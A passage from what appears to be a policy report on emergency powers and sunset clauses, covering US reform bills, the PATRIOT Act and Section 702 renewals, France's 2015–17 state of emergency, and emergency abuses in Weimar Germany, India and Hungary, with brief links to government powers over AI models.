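If Congress did not approve an emergency, the president could not declare another over the same circumstances for the rest of the term. H.R. 3908 would extend this to "substantially the same" circumstances. After the five-year limit, it would also stop later presidents from declaring the emergency again.

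Under the reform bills, Congress would approve the specific statutes the president wants to use. In most versions it could strike some from the list, so it could accept an emergency but refuse a particular power. Approval would not grant new authority, so a vote in favor of the tariff emergencies would not have saved the tariffs in court. If an attack kept Congress from meeting, the 30 days would start when it first convened.

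H.R. 3908 would also bar a president from using emergency powers to fund a project if Congress has refused money for it since the events that led to the emergency. This limit looks like a response to the border wall. The bill would also require the president to give Congress the "presidential emergency action documents," draft orders that administrations prepare for a catastrophe and keep secret. According to the bill, there are about 56 of them.

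The committee version of the REPUBLIC Act is the most relevant to a company that receives an emergency order. If the government targeted an American person or firm under IEEPA, it would have to give them notice at once and the record behind its decision within a week. It would normally need a warrant to block their property, and a court would review the case afresh instead of deferring to officials. An AI developer could use these rights to contest the evidence for an order while obeying it.

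### The tariff case under a 30-day rule

Suppose the 30-day rule in the first version of the REPUBLIC Act had been law in 2025, without the bill's separate ban on tariffs.

The February 1 emergencies would have expired on March 3 unless Congress approved them. Trump had postponed the tariffs on Canada and Mexico until March 4, so without approval they would never have started, and the first tariff on China would have lasted a month. The House would probably have approved the emergencies, since its Republicans stayed united on the rule of March 11. The Senate is harder to predict. It voted 51 to 48 against the Canada emergency a month later, and the same vote in March would have ended that emergency. But the result would have flipped if two of the four Republicans who voted against the emergency had switched, and they would have been under much more pressure in a vote with legal effect.

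The April emergency would have come up for approval by May 2. The Senate did vote on it on April 30 and split 49 to 49, with two opponents of the tariffs absent. Under present law, a tie leaves the emergency in force. On a resolution of approval, Vice President JD Vance could have broken the tie in favor, but if both absentees had attended, approval would have failed by 49 to 51. The survival of the largest tariff program might therefore have depended on which senators attended the vote.

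The deadline for Brazil would have been August 29, during the summer recess. The bill would have party leaders call members back from a long recess, but only if both minority leaders agreed. Either could have refused and let the emergency expire, although the president could still have summoned Congress under the Constitution. Giving each minority leader the power to refuse hardly matters for a disputed tariff, but it would be dangerous in an AI crisis that began in August.

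The calendar trick would also not have helped House leaders. The 30-day limit would be ordinary law, which a House rule cannot suspend, and stopping the approval procedure would have ended the emergency. H.R. 3908 is weaker on this point because it counts only days on which the chambers meet. A House "legislative day" ends when the House adjourns, so leaders could make one last much longer than 24 hours by recessing instead.

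Even after a defeat in Congress, Trump could have argued that fentanyl and the trade deficit are different circumstances and put tariffs on Canadian goods under the April declaration. The bill does not define "the same circumstances," so courts would have had to decide.

This replay works only with the first version of the REPUBLIC Act. The tariffs relied on IEEPA, so the exemption in the other three versions would have left the emergencies under the present rules. Sponsors had good reasons to spare Congress dozens of annual votes on sanctions, but the exemption would also have covered the most far-reaching use of emergency powers in decades. The committee version would still have stopped the tariffs, through its ban. An order that restricted foreigners' use of an AI model could plausibly rest on IEEPA alone, and would then also be exempt from the 30-day rule.

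A better exemption might cover only freezing foreign property and similar sanctions, and leave every other use of IEEPA subject to a vote. The *Limiting Emergency Powers Act of 2025*, a simple 30-day bill that Representative Andy Biggs introduced in January 2025, goes further and applies to "any national emergency."

### Why reform has not passed

Emergency powers reform has had support in both parties for years. An earlier ARTICLE ONE Act cleared a Senate committee 12 to 2 in July 2019, and a coalition asked Senate leaders for a floor vote (Project On Government Oversight, *Bipartisan Coalition Urges Senate Leadership to Allow a Vote*). A House committee approved a version in September 2024 that never reached the floor. The Senate committee reported the REPUBLIC Act on December 19, 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended. The current ARTICLE ONE Act has gone to three House committees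 and will expire with this Congress on January 3, 2027.

Some of the opposition is substantive. In a real crisis, a hostile majority could let an emergency lapse to damage the president, or demand concessions for its votes. Thirty days is also long enough to do a great deal of harm. And when the president's party controls both houses, the vote may be a formality that gives a bad declaration more legitimacy. Even so, the Congressional Budget Office thought the 2019 bill might lead to fewer or shorter emergencies, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That would be a real gain even if Congress never voted one down.

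The political obstacles look larger than these objections. A reform bill needs either the signature of the president whose powers it would cut or a two-thirds majority in both houses, which Congress also needs, and cannot get, to end a contested emergency. The bill's supporters also want it for different reasons. In *Rep. Roy & Rep. Cohen Introduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), published by Rep. Chip Roy's office, Roy bases his case on COVID-19 and Anthony Fauci, while Cohen objects to an emergency that dates from the Carter administration. Neither mentions the tariffs. This omission helps hold the coalition together, but it suggests that Republican support may depend on not treating the bill as a judgment on Trump.

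Many members may also prefer the present system. If emergencies lapsed unless Congress approved them, members would have to vote on every new one that the bill covered, and House Republicans spent most of a year avoiding such votes.

In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) argues that presidents have too often tried to turn emergency powers into "blank checks" and that Congress now has an opportunity to begin constraining them. Somin is a law professor who helped represent the small importers in the tariff litigation. Their victory could make reform easier, because a president who can no longer use IEEPA for tariffs has less to lose by signing a reform bill. It could equally persuade members of Congress that the courts have solved the problem. The current bills would apply immediately. A bill that took effect only after the next presidential election might have a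 better chance of becoming law, because neither party could be sure whose president it would bind.

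## Sunset clauses in practice: US surveillance, export controls and the French state of emergency

The US reform bills assume that legislatures will sometimes refuse to extend an emergency if they have to vote on it. Sunset clauses have been common in surveillance, trade and counterterrorism law for decades, so there is a record of what legislatures did when powers were due to expire.

In theory, a sunset clause forces a vote that leaders might prefer to avoid. It can also force disclosure, since legislators can ask how officials have used a power before renewing it. Reformers gain leverage because they can demand changes in return for their votes. But a sunset clause may make a grave power easier to pass, by letting doubtful legislators treat it as temporary. Antonios Kouroutakis's *The Constitutional Value of Sunset Clauses* (2017) defends sunset clauses as a way for a legislature to keep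 control of powers it gives the executive. John Ip's *Sunset Clauses and Counterterrorism Legislation* (2013) is more cautious about how much real review happens before a renewal.

### The USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 to 2020

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Act widened the government's surveillance powers, and 16 of its sections were due to expire on December 31, 2005. Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, suggests that Congress may have added expiry dates to the most disputed powers because of concerns about civil liberties.

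Congress missed the 2005 deadline and gave itself two short extensions. On March 9, 2006, little more than four years after the temporary powers were enacted, President Bush signed a renewal that made 14 of the 16 sections permanent.

Three powers kept an expiry date. Section 206 allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a target who changes phones. Section 215 let the FBI obtain a court order for "any tangible thing" relevant to an intelligence investigation, such as business records. The third, a "lone wolf" provision from a 2004 law, covered foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to a group or government. Counting the two short extensions, Congress extended these powers nine times, to dates in February and March 2006, December 2009, February 2010, February and May 2011, June 2015, December 2019 and March 2020, when the last extension ran to March 15. Congress renewed the lone wolf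 provision even after the Justice Department acknowledged in 2009 that it had never used that power.

The 2006 renewal did bring some reforms. It let companies challenge Section 215 orders in court and required a senior FBI official to approve requests for library, medical and tax records (Yeh and Doyle, 2006, *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005*). It also ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to audit the FBI's use of its powers. The first audits, published in 2007, found widespread misuse of national security letters, which are demands for customer records that the FBI issues without a judge. The audits are good evidence that a renewal can force disclosure, although they came a year after Congress had voted.

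Section 215 is evidence on the other side. In 2006 the government secretly began using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, showing who called whom and when. Congress extended Section 215 four more times before Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), exposed the program in 2013. Some members knew about it from classified briefings, but the public debate before each vote left out the most important use of the power.

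Once the program was public, the next deadline led to new limits. The three powers expired on June 1, 2015, and one day later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which renewed them. Each Section 215 order now had to use a "specific selection term," such as a person, an account or a device, so it could no longer cover everyone in a zip code or every Verizon customer. The government could still collect phone records in terrorism cases, but only by starting from a suspicious number and moving out two steps, to the people it had called and the people they had called.

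The deadline was only one cause of the reform. Snowden's leak created the demand for it, and a federal appeals court had ruled the bulk program unlawful that May. But the sunset meant that members who wanted to keep the old program had to win a vote for it, when otherwise they could have kept it by blocking any reform bill.

In 2020 the House and Senate each passed a renewal but never agreed on a text. The House version, passed on March 11, would have ended the phone records program, which the NSA had found so error-prone that it had deleted three years of data. On March 16, a day after the powers expired, the Senate passed a 77-day extension (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2020), but the House did not take it up. The pandemic was just beginning, and President Trump later threatened to veto the longer renewal.

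The law on roving wiretaps and business records went back to its wording of October 25, 2001. The FBI could again obtain business records only from transport and communications carriers, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms. However, a grandfather clause let the FBI keep using the expired powers for any investigation begun, or offense committed, before the deadline. Investigations of large terrorist groups can stay open for many years, so the lapse probably limited the FBI less than the law's wording suggests. When Liu wrote a year later, Congress had still not restored the powers.

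### Section 702 and the lapse of June 2026

Section 702 of FISA, which Congress enacted in 2008, lets intelligence agencies make US communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The agencies do not need a separate court order for each target, and they had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025. They also collect Americans' messages to and from those targets, which the FBI can search without a warrant. The main dispute at recent renewals has been whether to require a warrant for these searches.

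In the previous renewal, in 2024, Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval rules for these searches into law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the FBI's own counts of searches for Americans' data as 119,383 in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Searches fell sharply, but the 2024 law adopted rules the FBI already had, so the approaching deadline may have influenced the bureau more than the new text did.

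The next deadline was April 20, 2026. Libertarian-leaning House Republicans used it to demand votes on privacy limits, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Congress punts on surveillance powers after failing to authorize a long-term extension* (2026). A five-year renewal failed, as did the 18-month renewal that Trump wanted, and Congress then extended the law to April 30, according to Michigan Public (2026). On April 29 the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191. Twenty-two Republicans voted against it and 42 Democrats voted for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries* (2026). The two chambers still had no deal, and the next day they passed a second stopgap, which was for 45 days according to WYSU (2026). The House vote was 261 to 111. Congress had postponed the April deadline twice without settling the argument about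 warrants.

The extension ran out on June 12. By then Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official with no obvious background for the job, to oversee the intelligence agencies, and Democrats opposed renewal in response, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). The House left for a recess on June 11 without passing another extension (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). Three days after the lapse, Trump refused to support a renewal unless Congress also passed an unrelated voting bill (Viviani, *Trump won’t back FISA renewal unless Save America Act passed too*, 2026). A sunset clause gives leverage to anyone whose vote or signature the renewal needs, and they may use it for purposes unrelated to the power.

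Senior senators had warned of a "significant gap in foreign intelligence collection," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but collection continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force remain valid until they expire, even though the law behind them is no longer in effect. The secret court that supervises the program had approved a new one-year authorization on March 17, 2026, about a month before the original deadline. The government can therefore collect until March 17, 2027. The Brennan Center notes that Yahoo tested a similar rule in 2008 by refusing to comply with an order after an earlier surveillance law had lapsed, and that it lost.

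This arrangement has removed much of the urgency. A month after the lapse, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found lawmakers in no hurry to act. The arrangement has also helped reformers, who can hold out for a warrant requirement without anyone plausibly blaming them for an attack the program would have caught. Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic, told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that real reform had never felt so close. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, seems to agree and wants to renew the law before the new Congress meets. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, quotes him arguing that next year it would be "a very different 702." Some supporters hope to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress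 nearly always passes. That would meet the requirement for a vote but give members little chance to vote on surveillance itself.

If Congress does nothing by March, the agencies will generally need a court order based on probable cause for each target, which looks unworkable for hundreds of thousands of targets. Anticipating this, two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, sent a letter on June 6 urging the administration to find other ways of collecting the intelligence and, "if necessary," to draft an executive order to fill the gap. It is doubtful that such an order would be lawful, because Congress wrote FISA to restrict surveillance conducted on the president's authority alone. But a president had used an executive order to replace an expired law before.

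### Export controls without an export law

The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the government restrict exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Congress made it temporary, and it lapsed in 1994. Late in 2000 Congress revived it until August 20, 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization* (2002).

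On August 17, three days before that deadline, President Bush declared a national emergency under IEEPA and ordered the existing export rules to continue. In the order, he cited the threat from foreigners' unrestricted access to US goods and technology "in light of the expiration" of the act (Bush (2001), in *Continuation of Export Control Regulations*). In the title of his first report to Congress, he described the emergency more directly as "caused by the lapse" of the law, which Congress had not renewed (Bush (2002), in *Periodic Report on the National Emergency*).

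Congress tried to pass a new export law, and the Senate approved a bill by 85 to 14 on September 6, 2001, but the House version picked up 35 amendments in one committee and more in another. Fergusson (2003), in *The Export Administration Act*, attributes the difficulty partly to a continuing conflict between national security and commercial interests. Since the controls stayed in force under IEEPA, neither side had to accept a compromise it disliked. Congress even strengthened this substitute in the 2006 PATRIOT Act renewal, which doubled the maximum prison term for violating IEEPA from 10 to 20 years.

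Presidents then renewed the emergency every year. In the 2013 notice, copied by the compliance firm Visual Compliance (2013), the president said the emergency "must continue" because Congress had not renewed the act. In 2018 Congress passed a permanent law, the Export Control Reform Act, which replaced most but not all of the old act. The president was still renewing the 2001 emergency in August 2020, according to Visual Compliance (2020).

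It is hard to call this an abuse, because hardly anyone in Congress wanted the controls to disappear and ending them suddenly would have been dangerous. But under emergency powers, controls that would have lapsed by default continued by default for 17 years. If another law contains a standby power that can be used for the same purpose, a sunset clause may move a power from Congress's control to the president's. The example is also relevant to AI because the government has since used export controls to restrict AI models.

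### France, November 2015 to November 2017

France's state of emergency rests on a law passed in April 1955, during the Algerian War. The government can declare one by decree, but only parliament can extend it beyond 12 days. The emergency therefore lapses by default after a very short time, which is close to what Ackerman recommends.

President François Hollande declared a state of emergency on the night of November 13, 2015, during the attacks in and around Paris that killed 130 people. It let the interior minister place people under house arrest and let prefects, the state's local representatives, order home searches, both without a judge's approval. Parliament extended it six times.

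| Law signed | Emergency extended to | Vote in the National Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| November 20, 2015 | February 26, 2016 | 551–6 |
| February 19, 2016 | May 26, 2016 | 212–31 |
| May 20, 2016 | July 26, 2016 | 46–20 |
| July 21, 2016 | January 2017 | 489–26 |
| December 19, 2016 | July 15, 2017 | 288–32 |
| July 11, 2017 | November 1, 2017 | 137–13 |

The 12-day limit worked as written, and parliament voted within a week. But deputies voted days after a massacre, and only six opposed the extension. The law extending the emergency also widened the grounds for house arrest. The government now needed only serious reasons to think that a person's behavior posed a threat, rather than having to show that their activity was dangerous.

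By May 2016 the emergency was losing support. Only 66 of the 577 deputies voted for or against the third extension, which no longer allowed the searches. On July 14 Hollande announced that the emergency would end that month. That night a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. A week later parliament extended the emergency for six months, its longest extension up to then, and brought the searches back. It is questionable whether the emergency could have prevented such an attack, since it was in force at the time.

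The 1955 law had a second sunset clause, which ended any extension 15 days after a government resigned. Prime Minister Manuel Valls resigned in December 2016 to run for president, so Parliament passed the fifth extension a month early. It exempted that extension from the rule so that the resignations that normally follow an election would not end the emergency in 2017.

Officials soon used the powers against people with no connection to terrorism. Before the UN climate conference in Paris in late 2015, the interior minister put 24 environmental activists under house arrest. Some challenged the orders, but on December 11 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, upheld them. It ruled that the government could use emergency measures against threats to public order unrelated to the danger that had led to the emergency. It also accepted that police busy with terrorism could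 not cope with violent protests as well.

This continued in 2016 during protests against labor law changes. Amnesty International (2017), in *A Right Not a Threat*, counted 639 orders banning particular people from protests, 574 of them connected with the labor law. Prefects relied on a power to keep people out of an area, which the Constitutional Council struck down in June 2017, after 19 months of emergency.

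The searches also served their stated purpose poorly. In early 2016 Amnesty reported that more than 3,000 searches had led to five terrorism investigations. This figure understates their value, because a search can disrupt a plot or produce intelligence that never reaches a prosecutor. Over two years the authorities carried out roughly 4,500 searches and put about 750 people under house arrest.

The public knows these numbers partly because the first extension required the government to keep parliament informed, and a committee of the National Assembly monitored the measures. France did better in this respect than the United States had with Section 215, but the information did not persuade deputies to end the emergency.

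President Emmanuel Macron ended the state of emergency on November 1, 2017, two days after signing a counterterrorism law that put similar but narrower powers into ordinary law. Officials could use the individual restrictions only to prevent terrorism, could not confine a person to an area smaller than a town, and could impose them for 12 months at most. A judge had to approve searches in advance. These limits were real improvements, especially for protesters. But the government no longer needed to declare an emergency or ask parliament for extensions to use the powers.

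Parliament set the four most disputed parts of the 2017 law to expire at the end of 2020. It then extended them to July 2021, and made them permanent that month with some changes.

### When a deadline has force

In these cases the deadlines usually forced votes, and the votes nearly always renewed the power. Neither the French parliament nor the US Congress ever voted down a power and let that decision stand. The powers that lapsed in 2020 and 2026 did so because members disagreed about the terms of renewal. Export controls are again the exception, because the emergency declaration meant Congress did not have to finish a bill.

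The evidence that sunset clauses give reformers leverage is stronger, but that leverage depended on two conditions. Legislators had to know how officials were using the power, as they did in 2015 and mostly did not in 2011. The government also had to lack an easy substitute. The public learned about the bulk collection of phone records from a leak, so it would be unwise to rely on a sunset clause alone for disclosure. The 2006 audits and the French reporting duty suggest that it is better to write reporting into the law from the start and have the reports arrive before the renewal vote.

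It is harder to establish whether sunset clauses make grave powers easier to pass, because nobody can rerun the vote without the clause. There is some evidence that they do. Dick Armey, the House Republican leader in 2001, insisted on expiry dates in the PATRIOT Act, and the French government offered one for the most disputed parts of the 2017 law. Even Germany's Enabling Act of 1933 had an expiry date. If a few doubtful members vote for a law because of its sunset clause and the law later becomes permanent, they have gained very little for dropping their objection. Legislators voting on such a law should probably ask whether they would accept it as permanent.

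For AI shutdown powers, the grandfather clauses may matter as much as the expiry date. If the authority lapsed while a dangerous model was offline, and every order lapsed with it, the developer could lawfully switch the model back on the next day. If existing orders survived, a government could issue a year-long order just before the deadline and keep it in force after the lapse, much as Section 702 collection has continued after its statute expired. A sensible compromise would let existing orders continue for a few weeks, long enough for a court to review each one, and would bar the president from reissuing them under another emergency law.

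## Germany, India and Hungary: legislatures that approved abuse

The French deputies and American legislators who kept renewing emergency powers were free to refuse. In Germany in 1933 and India in 1975, by contrast, the government jailed some opposition members of parliament before asking parliament to approve its emergency powers. Hungary's government did not do this between 2020 and 2026, but it held two thirds of the seats, enough to win every emergency vote it needed.

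### Germany: Article 48 before Hitler

The Weimar constitution of 1919 gave Germany a directly elected president and a chancellor who needed the support of the parliament, the Reichstag. Under Article 48, if public security and order were seriously disturbed or endangered, the president could take whatever measures were necessary to restore them, using the army if needed. The president could also temporarily suspend seven basic rights: personal liberty, privacy of the home, secrecy of the mail, free expression, assembly, association and property.

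On paper the Reichstag had a strong check on the president, who had to report every measure to it immediately and revoke any measure if a simple majority demanded it. This was a legislative veto, like the one the US Congress lost in *Chadha*. But measures had no time limit and stayed in force by default. The Reichstag also never passed the law that Article 48 called for to settle the details.

Friedrich Ebert, a Social Democrat and the first president, used Article 48 on 136 occasions by the usual count. Some of these uses helped save the republic. He invoked it against the Kapp Putsch, a right-wing coup attempt in March 1920, and against communist uprisings. On the night of Hitler's failed putsch in Munich in November 1923, he handed executive power to the army's commander, Hans von Seeckt, who gave it back a few months later.

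That is a good record for an emergency power, though it owed a lot to Ebert himself, and even he stretched the article. In October 1923 he used it to remove the elected government of Saxony, a coalition of Social Democrats and Communists. He also issued economic decrees during the hyperinflation, and politicians came to accept that an economic crisis could endanger public order.

The coalition government fell in March 1930 after a dispute over unemployment insurance. Ebert's successor, the monarchist field marshal Paul von Hindenburg, appointed Heinrich Brüning as chancellor. Brüning had no majority, but he could count on Hindenburg to sign decrees. In July the Reichstag rejected his budget plans, and Hindenburg put them into force under Article 48. On July 18 the Reichstag narrowly voted to revoke the decrees, as the constitution allowed. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day.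 Eight days later, with no Reichstag sitting, he issued a revised version of the decrees.

The constitution gave the president a separate power to dissolve the Reichstag, and its drafters had not ruled out using it to defeat a revocation. In the election that followed in September 1930, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. After that, the Social Democrats stopped voting to revoke Brüning's decrees because they feared that the president would dissolve the Reichstag again and that a new election would bring in more Nazis.

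| Year | Laws the Reichstag passed | Emergency decrees | Days the Reichstag sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 98 | 5 | 94 |
| 1931 | 34 | 44 | 42 |
| 1932 | 5 | 66 | 13 |

In September 1932 it happened again, more openly. Brüning's successor, Franz von Papen, had even less support, and the Communists moved to revoke his economic decree of September 4. Hindenburg had an order ready to dissolve the Reichstag, which cited the danger that it would demand the decree's revocation. Deputies voted no confidence in Papen by 512 to 42 while he was trying to hand over the order, and he treated the vote as void.

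Brüning and Papen's rule by decree can be partly defended. Somebody had to pass a budget, and after July 1932 the Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats, so the Reichstag could agree to cancel measures but could not agree on a government to replace the one it opposed. But three years of rule by decree got Germans used to a parliament that hardly met, and in July 1932 Papen used Article 48 to take over the government of Prussia, the largest state, along with its police.

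### The fire decree and the Enabling Act

Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor on January 30, 1933, and dissolved the Reichstag two days later. On the night of February 27 the Reichstag building burned. The next day Hindenburg signed a decree, again under Article 48, that suspended all seven rights "until further notice." Its stated purpose was defense against communist violence. Police arrested thousands of Communists within days and soon used the decree against other opponents. Detainees had no right to a hearing before a judge. With the Reichstag dissolved, no legislature was sitting that could demand the decree's revocation. It stayed in force until 1945.

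The Nazis won 288 of 647 seats on March 5, and their conservative allies won 52. Together they had enough seats to govern, but Hitler wanted the cabinet to be able to make laws by itself, including laws that departed from the constitution. The Enabling Act therefore had to pass as a constitutional amendment, which required two thirds of the deputies to attend and two thirds of those present to vote in favor.

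The Reichstag met on March 23 in an opera house, with men of the SA and SS, the Nazi party's paramilitary forces, inside and around the building. All 81 Communists were in jail, in hiding or abroad, as were many of the 26 missing Social Democrats. The government's main procedural worry was a boycott, because the Social Democrats and the Catholic Centre Party could have denied it a quorum by staying away. The Reichstag first changed its rules so that deputies absent without an accepted excuse counted as present. It then passed the act by 444 to 94, with only Social Democrats voting against it.

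The act would have passed even if every missing deputy had come and voted no, because the 444 votes in favor were more than two thirds of all 647 deputies. The arrests mattered because they left the Centre Party unable to block the act alone. The party supplied 72 of those 444 votes, and in a full chamber it could have defeated the act by switching sides. With more than a hundred deputies missing, it could not, since the other 372 supporters made up 69 percent of those voting. A Centre deputy who voted no would have risked violence for a vote that probably changed nothing. Hitler had also promised the party's leaders that he would respect the churches and the courts.

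Under its sunset clause, the act was due to end on April 1, 1937, or earlier if another government replaced the one then in office. The leader of the conservative allies left the cabinet in June 1933, which arguably met the second condition, but by then nobody could enforce it. The act also protected the Reichstag, the upper house and the powers of the president. The government abolished the upper house in February 1934, and Hitler took over the presidency that August. A Reichstag with no opposition parties extended the act in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it himself in 1943.

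### India, 1975 to 1977

India's constitution originally let the president, acting on the government's advice, proclaim an emergency when war, external aggression or "internal disturbance" threatened the country's security. A proclamation lapsed after two months unless both houses of Parliament approved it by simple majority. Once they had, the emergency had no further deadline.

On June 12, 1975, a court in Allahabad found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of breaking election law in her 1971 campaign. It canceled her seat and barred her from elected office for six years. The Supreme Court let her stay on as prime minister during her appeal. On June 25 the opposition held a large rally in Delhi, where the veteran activist Jayaprakash Narayan urged the police and army not to obey illegal orders. That night President Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed signed a proclamation of emergency, citing internal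 disturbance. Gandhi's cabinet approved it only early the next morning. By then police were arresting Narayan and other opposition leaders, and the authorities had cut the power to newspapers in the capital.

Gandhi defended the emergency on the grounds that the opposition was inciting mutiny and trying to force out an elected government through street protests. Her claim of disorder had some basis, since the country had been through a national rail strike in 1974 and the assassination of a cabinet minister in January 1975. But disorder alone does not easily explain the timing, thirteen days after the Allahabad judgment. India was also still under the emergency declared during the 1971 war with Pakistan.

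Parliament met in July with prominent opposition members in detention. The upper house approved the emergency by 136 to 33 and the lower house by 336 to 59. Gandhi's Congress party had a large majority in the lower house, so she would have won there even with every opponent present. The detentions and censorship did more to prevent scrutiny than to change that result. Both houses suspended members' own bills and questions to ministers. Censors kept opposition speeches out of the newspapers, so few voters could read why members had voted against the emergency.

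Parliament then removed other checks. Within weeks, it passed an amendment barring courts from questioning the president's decision to declare an emergency. Another amendment took disputes over the prime minister's election away from the courts. Parliament also postponed the general election due in early 1976.

Nine high courts had held that they could still examine whether a detention followed the law. The government appealed, and on April 28, 1976, in *ADM Jabalpur v. Shivkant Shukla*, the Supreme Court ruled 4 to 1 in its favor. The president had suspended the right to ask a court to enforce the protection of life and personal liberty. The majority therefore concluded that no detainee could seek habeas corpus, an order requiring the state to justify a detention, even if officials had acted illegally or out of malice. At the hearing, Justice Hans Raj Khanna asked whether the government's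 argument would hold if a police officer killed someone out of personal enmity. The attorney general replied that there would be no remedy while the emergency lasted. Khanna dissented, and the government later passed him over for chief justice. The Supreme Court overruled the decision in 2017.

The next government appointed a commission under a former chief justice, J. C. Shah, to investigate. The Shah Commission counted 110,806 people detained or arrested, 34,988 of them detained without trial under the Maintenance of Internal Security Act and 75,818 arrested under wartime security rules. It also examined the sterilization campaign, which had become closely associated with Sanjay Gandhi, the prime minister's son, who held no government office. Officials had set a target of about 4.3 million sterilizations for 1976–77 and carried out 8.1 million, about three times the previous year's number.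 The commission recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and 548 complaints that officials had sterilized unmarried people. No one can say how many of the 8.1 million people freely agreed, because local officials faced quotas and could withhold pay, licenses or other benefits.

India's emergency ended because of an election, not an emergency safeguard. Gandhi called the election in January 1977, apparently expecting to win, and lost in March. Her outgoing government withdrew the emergency on March 21.

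### The 44th Amendment

In 1978 the new Parliament rewrote the emergency provisions, with the recent abuses in mind.

| Rule in 1975 | Rule after the 44th Amendment | Abuse it answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Internal disturbance" is a ground for an emergency | The ground is "armed rebellion" | Gandhi treated protests and strikes as an emergency |
| The prime minister's advice is enough in practice | The president needs the cabinet's decision in writing | Ministers approved the proclamation only after the president had signed it |
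| Both houses approve within two months by simple majority | Both approve within one month, by two thirds of those voting and more than half of all members | One party could approve an emergency with a bare majority |
| No deadline after the first approval | Both houses must renew every six months by the same special majority | The emergency ran for 21 months on one vote in each house |
| Only the executive can end an emergency | The lower house can end it by simple majority, and a tenth of its members can force a special sitting within 14 days | The government controlled what Parliament debated |
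| The president can suspend the enforcement of any fundamental right | The protections of life, personal liberty and fair criminal process stay enforceable | Detainees could not seek habeas corpus |
| Courts cannot question the declaration (added in August 1975) | Parliament repealed the bar | Gandhi's majority shielded the emergency from review |
| Ordinary law governs press reports of Parliament | The constitution protects substantially true reports | Censors suppressed opposition speeches |

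The special majority requirement would not have stopped Gandhi. In July 1975, 80 percent of votes in the upper house and 85 percent in the lower were in favor, and both totals exceeded half of all members. The cabinet would very likely have signed whatever she asked it to, since no minister objected on the morning of June 26. Renewal every six months would have given dissenters in her own party more chances to object, but there is little sign they would have taken them.

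The new ground of armed rebellion would have been a more serious obstacle, because a rally is much harder to describe that way and a court could now consider whether there was a rebellion. The rule on personal liberty matters most, because it would have removed the legal basis of the *ADM Jabalpur* ruling.

No Indian government has declared a national emergency since the 44th Amendment. The memory of Gandhi's defeat may explain this as much as the new text does. Governments also have other tools, including preventive detention under ordinary law. One clause of the amendment would have limited detention without an advisory board's review to two months instead of three, but no government has ever brought it into force.

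### Hungary: an act with no end date

Under Hungary's constitution, the Fundamental Law, the government can declare a "state of danger" and override ordinary laws by decree. In 2020, each decree lapsed after 15 days unless parliament agreed to extend it. Viktor Orbán's government declared a state of danger over COVID-19 on March 11, 2020, and asked parliament to extend all its emergency decrees, including those it had not yet written.

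The government needed four fifths of the votes to rush the bill through. It got about 72 percent, with 137 votes in favor and 52 against (XpatLoop, *Hungarian Opposition Votes Against Deviating From House Rules*, 2020). Opposition members refused because the bill had no time limit, and their refusal delayed it by about a week. Parliament passed the bill on March 30 by 137 votes to 53, when 133 were enough (Gorondi, *Hungary approves extra government powers, with no end date*, 2020).

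The Hungarian National Assembly's *Act XII of 2020 on the containment of coronavirus* (2020) kept the decrees in force until the end of the state of danger, and let the government decide when that would be. It also stopped by-elections and referendums for the duration. The opposition had offered to support wider powers than the constitution already gave, provided they were temporary and parliament could extend them, so the two sides disagreed mainly about the end date. A deputy minister, Csaba Dömötör, said that a limit was impossible because nobody knew how many months the struggle would last. That is a weak argument for having no date at all, because parliament could have been allowed to renew the powers if the struggle continued.

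The government also had a better argument. The Hungarian Embassy in Oslo's *Q&A on the Hungarian Coronavirus Act* pointed out that parliament could withdraw its authorization at any time, that measures had to be necessary and proportionate, and that general elections would go ahead. By this reasoning, the act even strengthened parliament. One legal objection, discussed by Verfassungsblog (2020), was that the government could reissue any decree parliament repealed. A simpler, practical objection is that the majority with the power to withdraw the authorization supported the government.

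The act expired on June 18, 2020, when the government ended the state of danger, although some critics had compared it to Hitler's Enabling Act and expected it to be permanent. Parliament had called on the government to end the state of danger earlier that month, with 192 votes in favor according to the Hungarian government's *Parliament adopted law about termination of state of danger*. But on the day the act expired, the government began a "state of medical crisis" under ordinary law, which it kept in place until December 2022.

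### From the pandemic to the war

A new state of danger began in November 2020 with the second wave of infections. This time the authorization lasted 90 days. When it ran out in February 2021, the government ended that state of danger and declared another over the same pandemic, and parliament gave a new authorization.

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, while Hungary's pandemic emergency was still in force. *Government by Decree* (Horváth, 2026) found that the government issued 44 emergency decrees over the next three months, and at least two thirds clearly dealt with the war, for instance by helping refugees find work. Many of these were sensible, but their legal basis was the pandemic emergency. On May 24 parliament amended the constitution to allow a state of danger over a war or humanitarian catastrophe in a neighboring country, and the government declared one that day. When the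 pandemic emergency ended a week later, 37 of its decrees carried over to the new state of danger. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2023), a human rights group, found that 19 of the 37 were much older than the war, including one that gave officials longer to answer freedom of information requests.

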